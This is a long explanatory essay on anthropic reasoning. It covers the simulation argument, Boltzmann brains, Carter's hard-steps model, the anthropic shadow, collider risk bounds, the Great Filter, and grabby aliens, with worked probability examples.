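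Call a civilisation posthuman when it has most of the technology that we can already show to be physically possible. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, and N_I the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The share of people with human-like experiences who live in simulations is then

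f_sim = f_P f_I N_I / (f_P f_I N_I + 1)

If 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those run ancestor simulations, and each of these runs a million, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. The simulated share is 100/101, or about 99%. For that share to fall to 1%, both fractions would have to be one in 10,000.

Since N_I could be far larger than a million, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation. If the third is true, we almost certainly live in a simulation too. The argument doesn't establish which alternative is true, and Bostrom divided his confidence roughly evenly among them.

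A civilisation could fail to become posthuman without dying out, for example by collapsing and staying primitive. A general lack of interest in simulations is harder to explain, since one wealthy enthusiast could run a great many. Nearly all advanced civilisations would have to lose the desire to run them, or ban them and enforce the ban.

The formula wrongly assumes that civilisations which run simulations have had as many people, on average, as those which don't, an error that *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrected. In the example above, one civilisation in 10,000 runs a million simulations. If every civilisation has 100 billion people before any posthuman stage, there are 100 simulated lives for each real one. But if the one that runs simulations has only a billion people to simulate, only about half of all lives are simulated.

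Bostrom and Kulczycki suggest two repairs. We can assume that populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, and that the number of simulations is much larger than any difference. Or we can use what we know about our place in history. They rank people by how close their births were to the invention of the first processor to run at one megahertz. Any history with such a processor and at least a billion births contains exactly one person with rank one billion. The 10,000 real histories therefore contain at most 10,000 such people, and the million simulated ones contain a million. Someone who knows they have that rank again has a 99% chance of being simulated, however large the other populations were.

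### Early lives become common again

In the model of 1,000 histories, only 1% of the people in a singularity history live before the singularity. Suppose each such history also includes 1,000 simulations of its first 100 billion lives. It would contain 100 trillion simulated people who seem to live before a singularity, along with the 100 billion who really do and the 10 trillion who come after. As a result, 91% of its people would seem to live before a singularity.

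This more than reverses the doomsday shift. If only one history is real and the prior probability of a singularity is 10%, the posterior under SSA is 17%, up from 0.22% without simulations. Under SIA, it rises from 10% to 99%, because a singularity history now has 1,001 times as many people with our evidence as a quiet one. SIA, which removes Pereira's conclusion, therefore strongly supports simulations.

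In both results, nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that a singularity has already happened in the simulators' world. Neither makes it likely that we are real people living before one. That probability is only 0.017% under SSA, even lower than before, and about 0.1% under SIA. Simulated people might go on to a singularity of their own, but Bostrom points out that simulating a civilisation that runs its own simulations would take a lot of computing power, so the simulators might end the simulation before that happened.

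### Are we equally likely to be any of them?

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from "99% of people like us are simulated" to "we are 99% likely to be simulated". Suppose 30% of people have a certain stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. You should be 30% confident that you have it until somebody tests you, even though no two people have the same experiences. He adds that if everyone bets that they are simulated, almost everyone wins. He also thinks the principle is much weaker than the assumption behind the doomsday argument, because it applies only where we can't tell which group we are in.

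Some critics think we can tell whether we are simulated. Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* argues that specific information about oneself should override the general proportion of people who are simulated. Wolfgang Schwarz argues that most programs that could generate a simulated world would produce experiences far poorer and more chaotic than ours. He sees no reason to assume that simulators would want rich and coherent experiences, or even that simulators exist. His point weakens the general idea that we might be simulated, but it does not affect Bostrom's formula, which counts only simulations detailed enough to give people experiences like ours.

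Birch objects in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism* that all our evidence about what computers can do comes from the world we see. If that world may be simulated, it is unclear why we should trust this evidence but not the evidence that we have biological bodies. A defender of Bostrom can reply that if the evidence about computers is accurate, most people like us are simulated, and if it is inaccurate because we live in a simulation, we are simulated anyway. This reply leaves out the possibility that we are real and wrong about computers or consciousness.

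Philosophers have recently examined this difficulty through Boltzmann brains, which raise the same problem because some theories predict vast numbers of them with experiences just like ours. Believing you are one seems to destroy your reason for believing it, which would leave you going back and forth. Adam Elga's *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) compares this to evidence from your own eyes that your eyesight is unreliable, and uses a simple Bayesian model to argue that the instability is an illusion. Pittard, in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge*, agrees that you shouldn't conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, since your only grounds would be what scientists have said, and a Boltzmann brain knows nothing about scientists. But he thinks a different worry remains, that your apparent evidence about the science is itself deeply misleading.

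Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2025), in *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain*, argued that evidence for countless duplicates doesn't confirm that you are one of them, and they also argued directly against indifference. In a draft with two colleagues, they now concede that two of their three arguments against indifference relied on questionable assumptions and that the third gives no new reason to reject it. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, still look for an alternative, because indifference has a strange consequence. Suppose engineers are about to perfect a way to keep people in vats and give them false experiences. Someone who accepts indifference and is sure they aren't in a vat must be confident that the project will fail or that humanity will end first, however well the work is going. Like Pereira's prediction, this one is made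 without any knowledge of the engineering.

Their alternative gives deceived observers less weight than undeceived ones in the same world. They argue that we may be entitled to trust our own experience because we couldn't inquire into anything otherwise, but that this gives us no reason to think other people are undeceived. If simulated people count as deceived, your probability of being simulated depends heavily on how much less weight they get. With 100 simulated people for each real one, giving each simulated person a tenth of a real person's weight only lowers that probability from 99% to 91%. Lowering it to 1% requires a weight of one ten-thousandth, and more simulated people per real one would require an even smaller weight.

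The discount also distorts the odds of fair coins. Suppose an undeceived person lives in a green room on Monday and dies that night, and then a fair coin is tossed. If it lands tails, another undeceived person lives in a green room on Tuesday. If it lands heads, Tuesday's person is deceived by a green light in a white room. On Monday, heads and tails should be equally probable, since the toss is still to come. But the discount gives Tuesday's person less weight after heads, which lowers the total weight of heads. With a factor of 0.1, the probability of heads before you take account of what day it is is 1.1/3.1, or about 35%. Dogramaci and colleagues compare this to Sleeping Beauty, where thirders face the same kind of problem.

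A narrower indifference principle might avoid Bostrom's conclusion without any discount. Builes defends a restricted principle in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, and Dogramaci and colleagues report that he prefers something like one limited to observers who exist at the same time. Ancestor simulations of our century would run long after it, so this version wouldn't require us to be indifferent between living now and living in one of them. It would still apply if another civilisation were now running simulations of people like us.

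Others doubt that rationality requires any particular probabilities here. Emily Adlam's *Against Self-Location* (2024) draws on Bertrand's paradox, in which giving all the possibilities equal probability leads to different answers depending on how we describe them. Bostrom says his principle avoids this problem because it covers only which observer you are. But we still have to choose what to count. Suppose there are 100 simulated people for each real one, but a simulated life lasts one day and a real one lasts 80 years. Then 99% of lives are simulated, but only 0.3% of days of experience are. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) also concludes that we probably can't derive rationally compelling probabilities for simulation or anthropic arguments from the structure of the physical world.

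*Realism about the external world* (2026) considers someone who will be scanned in their sleep and copied, with small changes, into many simulations. They may badly want to know which copy they will wake up as. Physics describes one person now and many similar people later, and on this view there is nothing further to be uncertain about. No experiment that other people could check would test the probability of waking up as a particular copy. If that is right, Bostrom's three alternatives still stand, because they concern proportions of civilisations and lives. But even if a large share of lives were simulated, we could not conclude from this that we are probably simulated ourselves.

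## What do our survival and evolution say about future technology?

Human intelligence evolved without a designer, which suggests that engineers could build something equally intelligent. Humanity has also survived every danger so far, which suggests that it may survive new ones. Both inferences face the objection that anyone who can consider them lives on a planet where intelligence evolved and in a history where nothing has killed everyone, however improbable those outcomes were. This objection weakens the argument from evolution somewhat, but it weakens the argument from survival much less.

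### If evolution could do it, can engineers?

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared machine intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible long before people built aircraft, and he thought that evolved brains similarly show that machine intelligence is possible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) examines two versions of this argument.

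In one version, engineers rerun evolution on a computer by testing many variants of a program and building on the best ones. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10^25 neurons in total. To simulate that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second. (Their inputs imply a lower figure of about 10^34, not 10^31.) The fastest computer at the time managed 10^16, and a century of growth at the rate they describe would multiply that by only about 10^15. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, since natural selection also works on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. But Shulman and Bostrom can't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

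The other version doesn't specify a method. If evolution produced intelligence without foresight, the problem can't be extremely difficult, so people will probably solve it somehow. Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, and the selection effect makes this assumption hard to check.

### Luck that every observer would share

Suppose that under one hypothesis, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and under another, which Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, it evolves on only one in 10^1000. Whichever is true, every evolved civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors. If your reference class is evolved intelligent beings, this evidence has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), so it doesn't favour either.

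This holds only if both hypotheses make it likely that observers exist somewhere. The selection effect can hide odds of one in 10^1000 only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can observe, but it could hide odds of one in 10^20 in a much smaller universe.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) leads to the opposite conclusion. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with people like us, so SIA multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone using SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

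However, SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence always appeared quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, so SIA may favour an intermediate difficulty. SIA also gives extra weight to hypotheses with many simulated people. Shulman and Bostrom note that this separately supports the feasibility of AI, because advanced AI would make it easier to create large simulated populations. These arguments all rely on the same rule as the presumptuous philosopher's, so they won't persuade anyone who already doubts SIA.

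### Abilities that evolved more than once

Under SSA, we can still learn from features of life on Earth that observers weren't bound to find. Bats and dolphins use echolocation, but a planet can produce intelligent observers without it. Suppose we initially think echolocation is as likely to evolve on every planet like ours as on only 1% of them. Finding it on Earth then favours the first possibility by 100 to one.

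Shulman and Bostrom apply this idea to intelligence by looking for convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Our existence required complex brains to evolve in our own ancestors, but not in any other lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Yet octopuses developed large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and elephants are also highly intelligent, though their ancestors separated from ours more recently. Evolving brains like theirs from the first simple nervous systems therefore probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

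This evidence has several gaps. The common ancestor might already have had some rare feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for instance, evolved separately in many animals, but all use a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus brain might also work in a way that evolution couldn't extend to human-level thought, just as programmers can't easily extend a chess program to other tasks.

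No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This might mean that the last stage in evolving it is very hard. But the first species to complete that stage might also prevent others from following, by taking over their habitats or driving them extinct. Most civilisations would then be alone on their planet even if the last stage was easy.

### Carter's hard steps

Carter noticed in 1983 that intelligent life took roughly half the Sun's expected lifetime of 10 billion years to appear on Earth. He saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star, so the time evolution typically needs could easily be far shorter or far longer than 10 billion years. If it were far shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it is far longer, almost every planet's star dies before intelligent life evolves there, and in the rare exceptions it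 tends to evolve late. Carter concluded that intelligent life is very unlikely to evolve on any given planet.

In his model, the delay comes from a few hard steps, which are transitions that intelligent life requires but that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from Robin Hanson to explain what survivors of such a process would see. Someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. Nearly everyone fails, but in the rare successful attempts the three hardest locks all take about the same time, because anyone who spent much longer on one of them ran out of time. Even a lock that needed a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt.

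The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*^n. If a planet is habitable for a total time *H*, then among the planets that complete every step,

share that finish by time t = (t / H)^n

average finishing time = H × n / (n + 1)

By later estimates, the Earth will stay habitable for only about another billion years, so humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through. That is when successful planets would finish, on average, if there were four hard steps. With seven steps, 21% of successful planets would finish as early as the Earth did. With 20 steps only 1% would, and with 100 steps about one in five billion. The selection effect could therefore hide a few extremely difficult steps, but not a long series of them.

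In this model, the hard steps before the last one fall at random over the time leading up to it. If there were four steps, the chance that any of the first three happened in the past 6 million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, is about 0.4%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step occurred in that period.

This is less encouraging for engineers than it sounds, because a single hard step is enough to make intelligence rare, and the model doesn't limit how hard that step can be. One of Carter's candidates was the final development of the human brain. If that was a hard step, engineers may have to overcome whatever made it hard. But they can ignore the hard steps if those were the origin of life and of complex cells, because an intelligent machine doesn't need living cells.

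### Were there any hard steps?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. They examine five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells (the complex cells that make up animals and plants), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each appears to have evolved only once, and they are fairly evenly spaced, with an average gap of 0.84 billion years. Mills and colleagues accept that the model predicts this pattern, but they think other processes could have produced it.

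An innovation that appears unique may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages later dying out. Biologists used to think that eukaryotic cells had gained photosynthesis directly from bacteria only once, more than a billion years ago. They then learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know that it had happened twice. Some innovations may also prevent their own repetition. The origin of life, for example, led to photosynthesis, which filled the atmosphere with oxygen and so destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

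Carter found it hard to imagine why we would have arrived so late if evolution typically needed little time. Mills and colleagues suggest that we may be late because the environment took billions of years to change, even if each evolutionary transition was probable once conditions allowed it. Humans need at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history. They present this as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

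Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the model but adds these delays. He thinks that oxygen-releasing photosynthesis was itself an improbable step, and that its effects then took hundreds of millions of years to transform the planet. If no further step can occur during delays that add up to *D*, the average finishing time becomes

(nH + D) / (n + 1)

If the Earth is habitable for 5.7 billion years and delays take up 1.5 billion of them, two steps finish after 4.3 billion years on average and three after 4.65 billion. So two or three steps fit the Earth's history better than four. Watson counts the appearance of humans as one of these steps because he sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have evolved at any time in the past 500 million years.

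Astronomers may be able to test these theories by studying the atmospheres of distant planets. If there are no hard steps, most planets where life begins should eventually develop plenty of oxygen, provided they stay habitable long enough. Watson predicts that we almost certainly won't find a planet where this has happened. Oxygen can also form without life, so he recommends looking for methane alongside it, since the two together would be much stronger evidence of photosynthesis.

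Clear evidence of oxygen on other planets would suggest that photosynthesis evolves easily, but we still wouldn't know how easily a brain like ours evolves, which is the step that matters most for AI. The progress of AI research is more useful evidence, and this selection effect doesn't apply to it because researchers can observe their failures as well as their successes.

### The anthropic shadow

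In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories we could never find in our past because a catastrophe would have left no observers. They argued that estimates based on the historical record therefore understate the risk of events that might kill everyone. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, quotes their conclusion that we should have "no confidence" in such estimates for events certain to cause extinction.

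Suppose half of all worlds are safe, and the other half face a danger that has a 90% chance of killing everyone. You are alive after the time of danger. Out of 100 worlds, all 50 safe ones survive but only about five of the dangerous ones do, so ordinary updating gives a probability of 50/55, or 91%, that your world is safe. Someone who refuses to count survival as evidence, because you couldn't have observed anything else, would stay at 50%.

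SSA doesn't support this refusal, even though it is designed to take selection effects into account. Suppose there is only one world, and that equal numbers of people live before and after the danger if humanity survives. Under SSA, the probability that the world is safe and you live after the danger is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The probability that the world is dangerous, humanity survives and you live afterwards is 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/2, or 1/40. The odds are ten to one in favour of safety, which is 91% again. SIA gives the same answer, because every world in which you could be living after the danger has the same total population. Survival is evidence of safety because a dangerous world usually has no survivors, even though any survivors will always find themselves alive.

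We can get 50% only by changing the example. Suppose the universe contains so many worlds that some are sure to survive, and that either all of them are safe or all face the 90% risk. The answer then depends on which anthropic rule and reference class we use.

| Rule | Weight if all worlds are safe | Weight if all are dangerous | Probability that they are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1 | 1/10 | 91% |
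| SSA, with everyone in the reference class | 1/2 | 1/11 | 85% |
| SSA, with only survivors in the class | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The last row has the same structure as the objection to the evolutionary argument, since everyone in the class is certain to have the evidence. That is hard to avoid for evolution, because a planet where intelligence never evolves produces no observers. But the class in the last row leaves out people who live before a catastrophe, which is odd because they can wonder whether they will survive it.

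SSA can also bring the probability back to 50% in another way. If the danger keeps returning, a safe world might eventually have ten times as many people as a dangerous one that has survived so far. Living in your generation would then be ten times less probable in the safe world, which cancels the ten-to-one odds in its favor. This is the doomsday argument, which depends on how many people are still to come. It gives us no reason to think that our record of past disasters is biased.

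### What the number of past disasters tells us

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom's main example involves disasters that humanity might survive. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. In any period, there is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that people survive. Survivors will therefore find eruptions in about one in 11 of their past periods, and the true rate is 5.5 times the rate they see.

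Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks we should be estimating the unknown rate from what we have observed, rather than working out what survivors would observe if the rate were known.

Suppose 11 periods have passed with one eruption, and we are comparing a true rate of 1/2 with a rate of 1/11. The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 0.14% at the higher rate and 39% at the lower one, so survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to one. Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as probable at the higher rate, which is the effect that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom describe. Together, the two still favour the lower rate by about 70 to one.

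We get the same 70 to one by ignoring survival and treating the eruptions like coin tosses. Given that there was one eruption, humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it whatever the eruption rate, so our survival is no further evidence about the rate. With a long enough record, we should therefore become confident that the true rate is close to the observed one.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's geological record from a planet with no such volcanoes. Unlike anyone on Earth, she could have discovered that everyone there had died. But she and her contemporary on Earth have the same records, and Thomas thinks they should draw the same conclusion. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how probable it is under each hypothesis, and knowing that one is the Earthling rather than the Martian doesn't change those probabilities.

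Survivorship bias is real in other cases. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, the absence of fatal heart attacks among them is little evidence about the diet. If she had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence that the diet helps. People who appeal to the anthropic shadow treat us like the first group, although no researcher searched through many worlds to find one that survived.

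Thomas acknowledges that his argument relies on a controversial assumption, that we should trust the known chances of events even when those events affect how many people will exist. Some people who use SSA would disagree because of the doomsday argument.

Thomas applies the same reasoning to a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of the natural risk of human extinction. In their model, our species was a million times more likely to survive its 200,000 years if the annual risk was one in 100 million than if it was one in 14,000. They worried that this comparison might be misleading if a species needs a long time to produce anyone able to study its past. Thomas replies that the time needed doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so taking it into account changes the likelihood of our evidence by the same factor for every rate and leaves the comparison unchanged.

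### Particle colliders and the age of the Earth

Some people have feared that a particle collider could destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, turning the planet into an exotic form of matter, or triggering vacuum decay. In vacuum decay, space itself would drop to a lower energy state, which would destroy everything nearby and prevent new planets from forming. The usual reassurance, described in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), is that cosmic rays constantly cause the same kind of collisions in the Earth's atmosphere, on the Moon and elsewhere, and we are still here. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983.

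In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom argued that we would still be here even if vacuum decay typically sterilised a region like ours every 10,000 years, because observers exist only where it hasn't happened. They looked for a limit on the rate that didn't rely on our survival. The ages of planets and stars provide one for many kinds of disaster. For vacuum decay, they used the Earth's late formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang.

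Suppose vacuum decay happened once every billion years on average. Observers on a planet that formed 3 billion years before the Earth would need their region of space to survive 3 billion fewer years than ours has, which is about 20 times as likely. Unless very few planets formed that early, most observers would live on planets that formed before ours. If we are typical, such disasters must therefore be rare. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this reasoning with a model of when planets formed and concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once every billion years.

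Dangerous collisions happen far more often in nature than in colliders, and Tegmark and Bostrom take the risk from colliders to be at most a thousandth of the natural risk. This gives their upper limit of one in a trillion (10^−12) a year. The limit assumes that the physics is right and that collisions equivalent to those in the experiments occur more often in nature. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument is surely much greater than one in a trillion.

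In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2005) objected that we can't use the Earth's age to infer the risk of disasters that destroy only existing planets. If such disasters happen at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.5 billion years doesn't depend on when it formed. Kent withdrew the paper two days later. He is right about such disasters, but vacuum decay would also prevent new planets from forming, so the argument from the Earth's age still works for vacuum decay.

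Thomas argues that Tegmark and Bostrom didn't need to avoid using our survival as evidence. Their method implies, at 95% confidence, that vacuum decay events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. The minimum rises to about 4.5 billion years if the universe's 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay here are treated as ordinary evidence. The two figures differ by less than a factor of two, so anyone unsure about the anthropic shadow loses little by using the more cautious one.

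### What is a short record worth?

Nuclear weapons and AI have no natural counterpart, as particle colliders do in cosmic rays, so we can't use billions of years of cosmic history to put an upper bound on their risk. We can use only the years since people invented them. If the annual risk of extinction is a constant *r*, the chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − r)^t. The table shows how high *r* would have to be for us to have had only a 5% chance of surviving this long.

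| Years without extinction | Annual risk that gives a 5% chance of surviving that long |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 81 (from 1945 to 2026) | 3.6% |
| 200,000 | 0.0015% |

None of these figures is corrected for selection, and even without that correction the short records are weak evidence. Our survival for the 81 years since 1945 is evidence against an annual extinction risk of 3.6% or more from nuclear weapons, but a risk slightly below that would still give us a more than 90% chance of extinction within the next century. The same record hardly distinguishes between lower risks. Our chance of surviving this long would be 92% if the annual risk were 0.1% and 44% if it were 1%, so the record favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Five or ten years without an AI catastrophe would be much weaker evidence.

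We have better evidence about disasters that leave survivors. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave billions of people who knew it had happened, so selection effects do little to bias our observation that no such war has occurred. We can also count near misses, such as the false missile warning of 1983. Suppose there have been five crises, each with the same chance of ending in nuclear war. Avoiding war in all five favours a 10% chance over a 50% chance by about 19 to one, but it favours 10% over 20% by less than two to one.

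Some people apply the anthropic shadow to the future. The blogger akarlin (2025) suggests in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* that if AI is likely to kill everyone soon, we should expect a war over Taiwan or some other disaster to delay it, because most observers live in worlds that survive. He treats this as a hypothesis and doesn't defend the anthropic reasoning behind it. A large later population doesn't make such a delay more likely for people alive now. In the model of 1,000 histories, 10% of early people had a singularity ahead of them, however many people lived after it. If the survivors simulated their ancestors, more people would seem to live in our time, but most of them would be simulated, and they wouldn't make a real war more likely.

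The calculations above also assume that the risk stays constant, which is reasonable for volcanoes over long periods but not for a technology that is changing quickly. If AI systems become much more capable each year, ten safe years with weaker systems are mainly evidence about the risk from weaker systems. Those years could also be evidence about future risk if people noticed problems and corrected them before building the next system, since that habit might last even as the systems change.

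## What does a sky without visible civilisations say about our technological future?

We know the history of only one civilisation. If others reached our stage long ago, their fates would be better evidence about where technology leads, but astronomers have found no sign of any. Michael Hart in 1975 and Frank Tipler in 1980 argued that this is very surprising if other civilisations exist, because a machine that could travel to another star and build copies of itself there could fill the galaxy in far less time than the galaxy has existed. They concluded that nobody in our galaxy has ever launched such a machine, and therefore that no advanced civilisation has arisen here before us. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reviews the many replies. Most give reasons why a civilisation might stay at home, but those reasons have to apply to every civilisation, because a single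 exception could fill the galaxy.

A singularity makes the puzzle harder, since it would presumably let a civilisation build these machines. If civilisations commonly went through a singularity and then spread, we should see the results.

### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson coined the term Great Filter for whatever stops nearly all matter from becoming part of a civilisation that spreads among the stars. The filter could be one nearly impossible step or several difficult ones, and it could come at any point from the origin of life to technology we haven't invented yet. If a fraction p of suitable planets produce a civilisation at our stage, and a fraction q of those civilisations go on to spread visibly, then

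fraction of planets that produce a visible civilisation = p × q

An empty sky suggests that this product is small, but doesn't show which factor is responsible. If p is tiny, perhaps because evolution has to complete several hard steps, the filter is behind us and we could have a long future. If p is fairly large, q must be tiny, and almost every civilisation like ours dies out or stays small.

Without any special anthropic rule, the empty sky is only slight evidence for a filter ahead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that p is small enough to explain the silence and, independently, a 10% chance that q is. If q is that small, silence is certain. Otherwise, its probability is 50%. Observing silence therefore doubles the odds of a filter ahead, raising its probability from 10% to about 18%.

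*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* cites a 2018 analysis by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who suggested that our uncertainty about how often life begins spans more than 200 orders of magnitude, which leaves a high chance that we are alone. The lack of visible civilisations is therefore unsurprising, unless we adopt a rule that counts heavily against that possibility.

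### Why SIA favours a filter ahead

The self-indication assumption (SIA) is such a rule. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) combined it with the Great Filter and concluded that the filter is probably ahead of us. Two equally probable hypotheses about a vast region of space illustrate the argument. Under both, exactly one civilisation in the region ever spreads, so the sky looks equally empty. Only two civilisations reach our stage if the filter is early, but two million do if it is late.

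Suppose early and late filters are equally likely, and our civilisation has a one in two chance of spreading if the filter is early and a one in two million chance if it is late. Before we take our existence into account, our chance of spreading is the average of the two, about 25%. A late filter means a million times as many people at our stage, so SIA multiplies its odds by a million, and our chance of spreading falls to about one in a million. Hanson accepted the argument in a post called *Very Bad News*, where he drastically raised his estimate of the risk to humanity's survival and became much keener on building refuges.

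It may seem strange that SIA cancels the doomsday argument and then leads to such a severe warning. Grace explains the difference in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. SIA multiplies the likelihood under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), which is the share of observers in your position, by the total number of observers:

(people in your position / everyone) × everyone = people in your position

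In the doomsday argument, every remaining hypothesis includes exactly one person with your birth rank, so counting the people who could be you doesn't change the hypotheses' relative probabilities. In the Great Filter argument, the number of people who could be you is uncertain, because we know how many humans have been born but not how many other planets have people at our stage.

Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), compares SIA, SSA and full non-indexical conditioning (FNC). SIA and FNC always raise the estimated risk of extinction, while SSA gives a different result under some assumptions. Yet she says in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* that the three basically agree.

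In our example, the answer under SSA depends on the reference class. Suppose each civilisation has 100 billion people before it spreads, and another 10 trillion afterwards if it does spread. Only one observer in 51 lives before their civilisation spreads if the filter is early, but nearly everyone does if it is late.

| Rule | Odds in favour of a late filter | Probability of a late filter | Chance that we spread |
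|---|---|---|---|
| SIA, or FNC if nobody has an exact duplicate | 1,000,000 to 1 | over 99.99% | one in a million |
| SSA, with all observers in the class | 51 to 1 | 98% | 1% |
| SSA, with only people at our stage in the class | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% |

The 98% comes from the 10 trillion later people, as in the "universal doomsday" argument. If civilisations spread by sending out unconscious machines and have no later people, SSA leaves the probability at 50%, while SIA's answer stays the same.

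### What a filter ahead would have to stop

A filter ahead of us has to stop machines as well as the people who build them. If an AI killed its makers and then spread across the galaxy, the expansion would be as visible as if they had survived, so that kind of disaster does little to explain an empty sky. A war or an engineered disease that left no survivors would explain it, and so would a permanent collapse or a lasting lack of interest in expanding. Grace's argument therefore counts against a singularity followed by visible expansion, by people or machines. We can't infer from it whether a singularity will happen, or which of the other outcomes to expect.

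Stuart Armstrong at first accepted the argument, but *SIA won't doom you* objects that it leaves out time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, and the effect of any filter depends on how long civilisations have had to get past it. Suppose two million civilisations have all reached our stage recently and none has had time to spread. The sky would look empty and SIA would favour this hypothesis as strongly as a late filter, but there would be no filter ahead of us.

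This explanation would require very close timing. At a tenth of the speed of light, a machine crosses the Milky Way in about a million years, and planets have existed for billions of years. SIA supports both hypotheses equally, so we have to choose between them on other grounds, and a late filter doesn't require such a coincidence.

Simulations are a bigger problem for the argument. Suppose the one civilisation in our example that spreads runs a billion simulations of histories like ours. There are then about 1,000,000,002 histories with people who have our evidence if the filter is early, and 1,002,000,000 if it is late. The odds are nearly even again, and under SIA we are almost certainly simulated. Comments on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* report a similar result from a much more detailed calculation, in which SIA no longer implies doom once the model includes simulations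 of people like us. Anyone who accepts SIA and thinks such simulations are possible therefore has little reason to accept Grace's warning, though they have to accept that they are probably simulated.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, offer another explanation for the empty sky, which is that some civilisations are already spreading quickly but are too far away for us to see. Hanson and colleagues call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands in every direction at a steady speed, visibly changes the regions it takes over, and stops only where it meets another grabby civilisation. No new civilisation like ours can arise in a region a grabby one already controls.

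The model has three parameters. In any region that is still free, the chance that a grabby civilisation has begun by time t is

(t / k)^n

where n depends on the number of hard steps and k sets how common these civilisations are. The third parameter is their speed of expansion.

Hanson and colleagues use the history of life on Earth to estimate that n is between 3 and 12, with a middle estimate of 6. To estimate k, they treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin. This method doesn't require humans to become grabby. They compare it to judging a strange planet's gravity from the feeling that you could jump 1.3 metres there, which is evidence even if you never jump.

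We can estimate how fast grabby civilisations spread from the fact that we see no alien regions. In a universe that isn't expanding, a civilisation that began at a given past date and spread at half the speed of light would already have reached us from only an eighth of the starting places whose light has had time to get here, so we would probably see it before it arrived. At 90% of the speed of light, it would have reached us from 73% of those places, in which case we wouldn't be here to see it. The lack of visible aliens therefore suggests that grabby civilisations are either very rare or very fast.

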